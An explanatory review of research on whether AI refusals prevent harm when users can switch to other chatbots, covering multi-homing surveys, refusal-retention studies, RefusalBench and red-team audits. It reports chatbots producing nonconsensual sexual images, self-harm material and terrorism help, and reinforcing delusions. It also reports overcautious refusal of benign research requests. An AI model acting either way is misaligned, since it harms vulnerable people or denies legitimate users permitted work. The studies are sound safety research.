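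A hiring simulation shows how large the overlap between real models can be. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models score real CVs against job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each used one of the models and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the 20 firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but with the language models the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, just as some requests deserve a refusal from every model. The simulation doesn't measure how often models refuse the same requests, but it shows that the independence formula can be badly wrong.

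Similar training may be part of the reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. The same factors could make refusals more alike, although refusals also depend on what each company decides to allow.

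Companies can make very different decisions about what their models refuse. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 15 biology requests designed so that any well-aligned model should refuse them. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, while three refused only about 1% of the time. Average refusal rates varied much less between requests, from 49% to 70%.

A user's chances therefore depend heavily on which models they try. Someone who tries five of the strict ones will almost always be refused, while any of the three lenient ones will nearly always answer. For a determined user who knows which model to pick, c is about 0.99. If q is still 0.9, the original refusals prevent only about 154 of 1,000 requests. These figures may overstate the user's success, since Weidener and colleagues checked the replies for refusals, not for whether the answers would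 have worked.

Overlapping refusals thus protect against people who try models more or less at random, but much less against people who know which model will comply. This makes GovAI's awareness condition important.

### When a restriction makes things worse

According to the formula, a refusal at worst prevents no harm, provided the second model's answer is no more useful than the first's would have been. But a restriction can cause harm if it annoys people so much that they switch to a riskier service for all their conversations, including those the original provider would have handled well.

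Take a provider with 100 million users and one serious harm per million users a year, or 100 in total. A new restriction halves the rate to 0.5 per million. The rate on a competing service is 2 per million. If the restriction drives 5 million users to that service, the annual total becomes:

- 95 million × 0.5 per million = 47.5 harms among those who stay
- 5 million × 2 per million = 10 harms among those who leave

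The total falls from 100 to 57.5. It would have fallen to 50 if everyone had stayed, so the departures cancel some of the benefit, but the restriction still prevents a good deal of harm. A third of all users would have to leave for the total to return to 100.

This break-even share is the reduction in harm for a user who stays, divided by the difference in risk between leaving and staying. Here it is (1 − 0.5) ÷ (2 − 0.5), or one third. The share is smaller for a less effective restriction. One that lowers the original rate only to 0.9 per million increases total harm once about 9% of users leave. The share is also smaller if the other service is much worse. If that service causes 10 harms per million, even the restriction that halves the original rate increases total harm once just over 5% of users leave.

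The calculation also treats everyone as equally vulnerable, which could be a serious mistake. Suppose the 5 million people who leave, 5% of users, accounted for 50 of the original 100 harms. The restriction still halves harm among those who stay, from 50 to 25. But if the risk to those who leave doubles on the other service, the harm among them rises from 50 to 100, bringing the total to 125.

Something like this could happen if a chatbot stopped talking whenever a user mentioned suicide. Most users would never notice, but those who did would include many of the people the provider most wanted to protect, and some might move to an app that handled the subject recklessly. A careful reply that continues the conversation would carry less of this risk than a flat refusal.

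### What the restriction is for

Companies restrict their models for different reasons, and switching undermines some of them far more than others.

| Purpose | Example | Does it survive switching? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop determined misuse | Refusing to write ransomware for a criminal gang | Only in part, unless the alternatives also refuse or are clearly worse |
| Stop impulsive misuse | Refusing to undress a classmate in a photo | Largely, if most people give up at the first obstacle |
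| Prevent accidents | Warning a user about a dangerous dose | Yes, for everyone who stays |
| Avoid taking part in harm | Declining to help someone stalk a former partner | Yes, whatever the user does next |

Some evidence on determined misuse comes from websites for deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put real people into sexual images without their consent. In April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing such images. MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites, shut down within a week. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three other sites, using activity in each site's non-deepfake pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the new law and the closure.

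Deepfake activity on all three sites stayed at or above the expected level, and posts and requests increased. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved rather than stopped. Their data fit that explanation, but they can't tell how much moved because they didn't follow individual users or measure how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes. The increase on one site also began before the closure. Still, the results make it unlikely that the closure and the prospect of a new law scared off many of the remaining sites' users.

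But even committed users don't always get what they want. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) is a study of a forum where people seek and share synthetic sexual images of real people. Of 26,523 requests, other users fulfilled only 983, or 3.7%. For requests to make a new image, the rate was just 0.4%. These counts would miss any help given in private. The forum also relied on volunteers with limited time, whereas an AI model can answer everyone who asks, so c is probably much higher when the alternative is another model.

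One provider's restrictions may still prevent impulsive misuse, because the person may not want the result enough to look for it elsewhere. A warning system on Pornhub in the United Kingdom offers a rough comparison. From 2021, the site displayed a warning when someone used a search term associated with child sexual abuse material, and in 2022 it added a chatbot that directed people to a confidential support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2.2 million sessions in which at least one warning appeared. In almost 82% of them, the user saw only one warning. In about 0.15%, the user kept making such searches after seven warnings.

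This suggests that many people stop when they meet a small obstacle, but there were no data from before the warnings began, so some of these people might have made only one such search anyway. Scanlan and colleagues also counted sessions rather than individuals and couldn't see whether anyone continued on another site. But they found that people who began a session with one of these searches typically stayed on Pornhub after the warning and watched its legal videos, rather than immediately leaving to search elsewhere.

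The Grok scandal of January 2026 shows what can happen when a popular service lacks such an obstacle. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, would edit photographs of real women to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. In nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. That was more than the collections on other websites held, even though tools for making such images had been available for years.

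The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a higher total of about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group used an AI tool to classify a sample, and its total doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from entirely invented images. Both estimates are large enough to suggest that many users had never bothered to look for a specialised tool, though publicity and novelty probably increased the numbers too.

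xAI, the company behind Grok, first limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Days later X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. A count of similar images on other services before and after that change would have been a useful test of displacement, but none of these accounts includes one.

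Safeguards against accidents work best when users hardly notice them. A model that corrects a dangerous dose while answering the rest of the question gives users no reason to switch. If a model refuses to discuss medicines at all, some users will ask a less careful one, and the break-even calculation starts to matter.

A company that refuses requests only because it doesn't want to take part in harm may also have a legal reason to refuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines in turn, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other four. Courts in some places would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

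Several AI companies might be in a similar position if their models all contributed to the same victim's injury, for example by producing sexual images of her. Williams and colleagues don't give a full legal analysis, but they think the case could be particularly strong against a company that had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it to match a competitor. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had once guarded against it.

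## How often users switch, and whether refusals cause it

People who already use several assistants can take a refused request to another one with almost no effort, so displacement depends partly on how common this multi-homing is. Published figures for multi-homing range from about 20% to 93%, mainly because researchers asked different people about different periods.

### How many people use more than one assistant

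Awan, Munaf and Noor (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025. Of the 237 people in their main sample, 170 gave complete data on the assistants they had actively used in the past six months. Of these, 82.4% had used two or more, and 52.9% three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible.

The survey recruited respondents mainly through Reddit forums about AI and through professional networks, and about 80% of them used AI daily or almost daily. Six months is also long enough that someone who left ChatGPT for Claude in the third month and never went back would count as using both. *LLMartini* (2025) reports the highest figure, 93%, from a survey of users conducted during the development of a tool for working with several models at once.

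Surveys of the general public suggest less overlap. The polling company Ipsos (2026) questioned 2,021 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March 2026. About half had used an AI service in the past week, including 31% who had used ChatGPT, 21% Gemini and 11% Microsoft's Copilot.

These shares set an upper limit on how many people used more than one service. They add up to 85%, but only about 50% of adults had used any service, so the average user had used about 1.7. Since every user had used at least one, at most about 70% of users can have used two or more. The true share is lower if some used three or more.

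Much of this overlap may also be incidental. Among the Gemini users Ipsos surveyed, 47% had seen an AI summary above their Google search results, while only 39% had typed a question into Gemini's own site or app. A person who chats with ChatGPT and reads Google's summaries counts as using two services, but may never have considered taking a refused request to Gemini.

The average number of chatbots per user also depends on the period measured. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that about half used chatbots. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the share who ever use each of seven chatbots. Those shares imply an average of about 2.3 chatbots per user, compared with 1.7 in the weekly figures.

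More AI users have tried a second assistant than rely on one, according to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted the answers to resemble the country's AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as one for coding and another for personal advice.

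Zou's respondents were probably heavier users than the public at large. In the previous month, 85.7% had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. By contrast, the venture capital firm a16z reported in March 2026 that only about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in the same week, a figure that excludes phone apps. The trade publication PYMNTS (2026) similarly reports that the heaviest users test several services, while mainstream and light users tend to settle on fewer.

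The larger number in Zou's survey may matter more for displacement than the smaller one. Someone who tried Gemini once and went back to ChatGPT doesn't rely on both but knows where to go after a refusal, and may still have the account. Paying for a second service is rarely an obstacle, since most people don't pay for the first. In the Ipsos survey, 4% of adults paid for a ChatGPT subscription themselves, and another 3% had one through an employer or school.

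### Switching and loyalty on OpenRouter

Surveys rely on people's memories, whereas the aggregator OpenRouter records which models its customers use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected OpenRouter's public usage figures from January to April 2025. Two popular coding apps and two popular chat and role-play apps each used a mix of models. Their individual users may not have done so, because an app's mix could come from users who each stick to one model.

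Fradkin also found that after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of competitors' models showed no obvious drop. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also grew quickly without an obvious drop elsewhere. If customers moved to whichever model was best or cheapest that month, competitors should have lost more. Fradkin concludes that customers see real differences between models, although brand loyalty or better integration with particular apps might also keep them from switching. The data leave out ChatGPT and other providers' own apps, and lean heavily towards programming and role-play.

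*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It concludes that no single model or provider is best for every use. Its authors work for OpenRouter and a16z, an OpenRouter investor, and both companies benefit if businesses believe they need many models.

Most groups of new users in the study soon stopped using the model they had started with, but many users in some early groups stayed. Of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve a particular problem for those users, who then built their software around the model they had chosen. Later groups had less reason to stay because by then several models could do the same work.

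The 40% includes people who left for a month or more and came back, so it suggests less loyalty than it seems to. Some DeepSeek users did this, perhaps after trying alternatives. Those who didn't come back could have moved to a competitor, switched to a newer model from the same provider or left OpenRouter altogether. A single account may also belong to a wrapper app with thousands of users.

Neither study can link switching to refusals. Fradkin had only totals for each model and app. Aubakirova and colleagues could follow accounts across models, but they had only metadata and not the text, so they couldn't tell a refusal from any other short answer.

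### Why people move or stay

In interviews and diaries, people mostly say they switch models to get better work done. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people aged 23 to 29 who already used several models to log each use for four days. The participants gave different stages of a task to different models, used faster models for simple jobs and checked one model's claims with another. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because it already knew their background. Three sometimes blamed a disappointing answer on their own instructions, which they rewrote instead of switching.

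Refusals are not among the reasons Pyo and colleagues report. This is weak evidence that refusals don't cause switching, because the study's ten participants were mostly graduate students, designers and developers doing work that models seldom refuse.

Restrictions annoy some users. In 329 written answers collected by Awan and colleagues, the most common frustrations were made-up facts and content filtering, and Grok's appeal differed from that of other assistants because of its looser content policy. But people can complain about a filter and still keep using the assistant, especially if they already take the occasional blocked request elsewhere.

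Monitoring could also put users off. Zou had respondents choose between hypothetical subscription plans and estimated from their choices that they valued avoiding human review of their conversations at $11.20 a month, or $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. They valued keeping their conversations out of training at only $2.97. People's real spending doesn't always match their choices in such experiments, but the results suggest that a provider whose staff read flagged conversations might lose some users who have never received a refusal.

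Changes in market share are weak evidence for any of these reasons. ChatGPT's share of global users fell to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, according to Sensor Tower data cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. A share can fall without anyone leaving, if new users choose other services. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Ipsos survey, found that Claude's weekly use among American adults rose from 3.0% to 4.4% within two weeks in March 2026. Epoch AI didn't establish a cause, and refusals are one of many possibilities. For example, some users have switched services over a provider's military contract.

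### A natural experiment on refusals

Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer isn't enough to show whether refusals drive people away, because the two groups asked for different things. People who send risky requests are more likely to stop after one message, whatever the model replies.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way around this problem. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, two users of Vicuna-13b, an older open-weight model, opened with an identical request for a more violent version of a gangster's speech. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who carried on. Which user got the refusal was nearly random, as it would be in an experiment.

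One pair proves nothing, so Kireyev applied the idea to many thousands of conversations:

1. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real exchanges on free chatbot sites. Kireyev kept those in which OpenAI's moderation tool found some sign of risk in the user's first message.
2. A separate AI model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Software turned each first message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
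4. Using the embedding and the risk score, statistical models estimated how likely the message was to meet a refusal, and how likely the user was to write again after a refusal or after an answer.
5. Kireyev combined these estimates to compare refused conversations with closely similar ones in which the same model had answered. Three other ways of making the comparison, including direct matching of near-identical messages, served as checks.

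The quantity he estimated is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that received one:

effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here E means the average, and T = 1 restricts it to conversations in which the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user writes again after a refusal and 0 if not. Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused conversation, so researchers estimate it from the similar conversations that the model answered. If 40% of refused users wrote again, and an estimated 50% would have done so after an answer, the effect would be −10 percentage points.

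Kireyev studied 15 models, some with two sets of conversations, for a total of 19 cases. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The effect in the other six was not statistically significant.

| Model | Conversations | Change in share writing again, in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
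|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | Yes |
| Two Vicuna models | LMSYS | Losses within the range above | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | No |
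| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general traffic | −1.0 | No |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | No |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | No |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | No |

Adjusting for content made a large difference in some cases. For Koala-13b, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to write again than other users, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests. A company looking only at the raw gap could badly overestimate how many users its refusals drive away.

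### How far the results reach

Kireyev measured whether a user sent another message in the same conversation. A user who stopped may have given up, started a new conversation with the same model or taken the request to a competitor, and a user who wrote again may also have been using a competitor's app at the same time. The results therefore don't show what share of users try elsewhere, which the previous section's formula requires.

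Refusals could change what many users do even if the average effect on whether they write again is zero. Suppose that, out of a hundred users, a refusal makes ten leave who would otherwise have continued, and makes another ten argue with the model who would otherwise have stopped. The total number who write again stays the same.

Users showed similar persistence in the GPT-3.5-turbo conversations. After a refusal, 41% of follow-up messages were empty, which makes the model try again and often produced the refused content. Of the follow-ups with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to a group of persistent users rather than to the model. These users' first alternative after a refusal was to try the same model again.

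The models are also old. Most date from 2023 and 2024, and none is close to today's leading systems, which may refuse different requests and word their refusals differently. Some providers now send a sensitive request to another of their models instead of blocking it. The wording of a refusal may matter a good deal. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, although the two may have been given in response to different kinds of request.

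Kireyev acknowledges that both chatbot sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in the risky sample, which shows how much the results depend on the users. The method also works poorly for very strict models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, which left too few answered ones for a reliable comparison.

Finally, near-identical requests may differ in ways the embedding doesn't capture, such as a hint of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's restrictions). In six of the 13 cases, a hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A smaller difference could overturn the results in the other seven.

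Kireyev's study improves on earlier evidence, which mostly recorded what people thought of refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' replies to the same prompt. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time overall and 4% of the time against a normal answer. Normal answers won 36% overall, and refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of access to current information, won 16%.

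Users judged ethical refusals less harshly when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and specific. But voting takes almost no effort, and the Arena showed both answers on the same screen. Someone who prefers the alternative answer when it is already there won't necessarily go looking for it.

### What happened after bans on social platforms

Researchers have had more success following people across websites after social media bans. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that after Reddit banned two hateful communities in 2015, more of their members than expected stopped using the site. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The study didn't examine what the members who left did on other sites.

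In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One consisted of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both communities ended up with fewer posts, newcomers and active users. But the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

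Only some members of the banned communities moved to other sites, and in one case those who moved behaved worse afterwards. AI users may find it easier to switch, because a person with a single request needs only one model that will answer, whereas a banned community has to rebuild its audience on a new site. But AI users also have less reason to leave the old service for good, since a refusal blocks one request and leaves the account open.

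### The number nobody has measured

No published study appears to show what share of refused harmful requests succeed with another model. A provider can see that its own model refused a request, but not what the user then does in a competitor's app. Zou makes the same point about platforms' usage data in general. Surveys have hardly addressed the question. Ipsos asked AI users how often they had to wait, got a weaker version of the model or saw a prompt to pay, but its list of obstacles didn't include refusals.

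Data from an aggregator such as OpenRouter could come closest to showing whether refusals cause users to switch. Researchers could look for refusals in the conversations that OpenRouter's customers let it store, then check whether the same account sent a nearly identical request to another provider's model within the next hour. They could also record whether the second model complied and have experts judge how useful its answer was.

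Measuring how often refusals cause switching would also require a comparison group, because some people routinely send the same question to several models to check the answers. If users sent 30% of refused requests to a second model, but also sent 20% of similar requests that had been answered, the refusals would account for only about 10 of the 30 percentage points. Kireyev's method of comparing near-identical requests could provide that group.

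The result would still apply more to OpenRouter's customers than to the public. Those customers can already use hundreds of models, so the result would overstate displacement among the public. People planning serious crimes are also unlikely to let an aggregator store their requests.

A panel of volunteers who let researchers record their use of every assistant would cover ordinary users better, including those who give up after a refusal. It could show how people respond to common refusals, such as those about medicines or sexual content, but serious misuse is probably too rare to study this way. If one user in a thousand made a seriously harmful request each month, a panel of 5,000 would record about five such requests a month, and fewer if those users were less likely to volunteer.

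Regular polling could provide a rougher figure at little cost. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly survey of about 2,000 American adults in October, which could easily include a question about what people did the last time a model refused their request. Few respondents would admit to planning a crime, so the best evidence about attackers may come from criminal investigations. A suspect's seized devices could hold conversations with several models, showing which ones refused, which one helped and how long the suspect took to find it.

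## How much competing models differ in what they allow

In 2026 three research groups put the same requests to AI models from several competing providers. They found that the models differed widely on biology and on everyday harms such as harassment, but agreed much more closely on not encouraging suicide.

### Biological research

RefusalBench, the test by Weidener and colleagues, contains more than the 15 plainly harmful requests described earlier. Its main part consists of 141 requests for help with protein research, arranged in 47 sets of three. Every request in a set asks for the same kind of work, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a protein, but the protein belongs to a different risk tier:

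- Benign: a human protein with no biosecurity warnings attached.
- Borderline: a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at the second-highest containment level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- Dual-use: a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest containment level or appears on the US government's list of dangerous agents.

In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues sent each request five times to 19 models, always with the same short system prompt. Other AI models then classified the replies. The table shows the share of requests that each of nine of these models refused.

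| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
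| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of benign requests and every dual-use request, while the other providers' models refused 12.9% of benign requests and 25.2% of dual-use ones. After adjusting for the type of task and the risk tier, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models. Because there were so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78.

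Almost none of the other models are close to the 25.2% average. Three refused more than 80% of dual-use requests, one refused 42%, and the remaining eleven refused 17% or less. The provider's country doesn't explain the differences. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are both Chinese, but their models are at opposite ends of the table.

Anthropic's refusals seem to come largely from filters around its models. Almost all the refusals (99.8%) cited safety policy, which suggests that the service gives a few standard refusals to many different requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, rather than to the models' training alone. Another host might run the same model with different filters.

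A smaller test covered five models with four other versions of the system prompt. The two Anthropic models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across versions. The other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one version included an instruction to refuse anything doubtful. So an operator can make a lenient model much stricter, at least on this subject.

### Why refusal rates can mislead

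Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues argue that a ranking by refusal rate would wrongly make it look the safest. They prefer a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses all dual-use requests and no benign ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.04. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, down from 0.67 for Opus 4.6, because it refused many more benign requests. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that.

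Those extra refusals give legitimate users a reason to leave and add no protection on the dual-use requests. A researcher working on a human protein could switch from Opus 4.7 to any of 13 models that refused at most 6% of benign requests.

Youden's J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. These requests are written as legitimate research, and someone developing a treatment for a dangerous infection might need the answer. When Weidener and colleagues calculated J with the 15 plainly harmful requests in place of the dual-use ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.13 to 0.92, which would make it one of the best models in the test.

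Neither measure captures partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 16% of the dual-use requests and partly answered another 64%, leaving out important elements or adding warnings. Eight other models also refused fewer than half of these requests and partly answered at least a tenth of them. According to Weidener and colleagues, a partial answer could be anything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to harmless background information. They haven't yet measured how useful these answers are, so how much a user loses by switching to one of these models is still unknown.

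### Four consumer chatbots

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on more everyday harms. They took their topics from a Canadian bill, introduced in June 2026, that would legally require chatbot companies to protect users. The tests covered sexual images made without consent, bullying of children, encouraging self-harm in children, hatred, incitement to violence and terrorism.

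In each test, one AI model played a user who kept pressing for a harmful answer, in English or French. Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. The audit consisted of 420 conversations, 60 for each product and route, and 145 of them (35%) ended with the harmful answer.

| Product | Harmful answers through the API | Harmful answers in the provider's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
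| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% |

Meta AI and Claude achieved similar results by different means. Most of Claude's refusals came in the model's own replies, while a filter in Meta AI blocked 87% of the conversations, usually in response to a harmless opening message. The filter probably turns away many legitimate users too, but Steel and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

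ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues tested through the API, so they can't tell whether the app's safeguards or the different model explains the gap.

All four products sometimes helped the simulated user find tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. ChatGPT did so in all six attempts in its app, Claude in four of six and Meta AI in two of six. Gemini did so in all six attempts through its API. Steel and colleagues consider these answers less dangerous than the self-harm material they obtained, because the answers mostly point to a tool. In two of six attempts at one self-harm test, Gemini's app produced material that a person could act on.

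The same chatbot could also refuse in one conversation and comply in the next. Steel and colleagues ran most tests three times, and in 27% of cases the repeats ended differently. The share was 50% for Gemini, 35% for ChatGPT and 5% for the Claude model tested through the API. Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, which wrote new messages each time. Even so, the results suggest that a user refused by one of the less consistent products may succeed by trying it again, without switching to a competitor.

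A new release can also change the results. When Google updated the Gemini model during the audit, the overall rate of harmful answers through the API rose only from 58% to 62%. But harmful answers about self-harm fell from 10 of 12 attempts to 4 of 12, while those about bullying rose from one of six to all six. A comparison between providers may therefore be out of date on a particular subject within months.

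### Suicide, psychosis and mania

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The versions dated from May 2024 to July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic.

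Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected people to human support more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement across the industry, but the newest models still differ enough that the choice between them matters a good deal to someone losing touch with reality.

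When a troubled user asked for fiction about suicide, most models would write it even if the details suggested that the story was about the user. Some also helped with farewell notes to relatives. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that models increasingly combine help and harm in one reply, for example by urging the user to seek support while still supplying the requested text.

Similarly, Steel and colleagues found that 49 of their 84 self-harm conversations included a crisis line or other source of help, but three of those 49 still ended with the harmful content. Transluce also found that the consumer apps weren't generally safer than the same developers' APIs, apart from displaying such resources.

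Two other evaluations suggest that the remaining problems are common to the leading chatbots. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mpathic, a Seattle company, compared six major models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled with subtle warning signs and long conversations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. This is compatible with Transluce's finding that referrals have increased, since referrals may have been rare to begin with.

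A provider that stopped its model from reinforcing delusions would protect its own users even if competitors did nothing, as with other safeguards against accidents. But someone who wants help with a farewell note has a reason to try another model if one refuses, and most of the models Transluce tested might help.

### When one lenient model is enough

An average refusal rate can't show whether a restriction works, because a user needs only one model that is capable enough and willing to comply. Suppose three models score 95, 90 and 60 on some skill, and a harmful task requires a score of 80. If the two best models refuse and the weakest complies, the user fails. If the model that scores 90 complies and the other two refuse, a user who knows about it succeeds. The refusal rate is two in three in both cases. For an easier task that requires a score of 50, the user succeeds either way.

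The plainly harmful requests in RefusalBench resemble the first case. The main models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot AI all refused at least 96% of the time, and the models that almost always complied were weaker. But a smaller OpenAI model refused only 11% of these requests, and a smaller Google model 45%. Someone who needed only modest help could have got it from a company whose main model had refused.

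The dual-use requests are closer to the second case, because Gemini 3.1 Pro at least partly answered 80% of them. A researcher whom Claude or GPT-5.5 refused could therefore often get some help from another leading provider. How much these answers would help someone with bad intentions depends on what the partial ones left out.

Everyday harms require less skill. Many models can write a cruel message to a classmate, so what a determined user can get depends largely on the most lenient popular chatbot. But McGill's simulated user was unusually persistent, so its success rates are weak evidence about people who give up after one refusal.

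### How far behind the open-weight models are

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the strongest closed models by some months. Their refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined user can get from them. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench, but its weights are public, so people can train the refusals out of it.

Users don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because some companies sell online access to open-weight models with the refusals already removed. For people who know about these services, restrictions on closed models can block only the abilities that the best of these modified models lacks.

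A gap of some months can still matter, because it gives software companies time to repair flaws and governments time to prepare. The general gap is only a rough guide to the gap on a specific task. RefusalBench also didn't measure how well the models would have done the work they agreed to.

### Agreement by subject

Providers agree most about weapons that could kill large numbers of people. As Steel and colleagues point out, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all address such weapons. All four also signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They differ more on research with both good and bad uses, where Anthropic refuses far more than Google. They don't agree on every violent crime either. The newer Gemini model gave help with terrorism in eight of nine English-language attempts.

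The leading providers now largely agree that a model shouldn't encourage suicide and should direct people to help, but they carry this out differently. In the McGill tests, Claude's app offered a crisis line or similar resource in 11 of 12 self-harm conversations, and ChatGPT's did so in six. Gemini's app usually kept talking, and it offered no such resource in seven of the 12. Meta AI blocked ten of 12. Someone Meta AI blocks might then switch to a chatbot that keeps talking without mentioning a crisis line.

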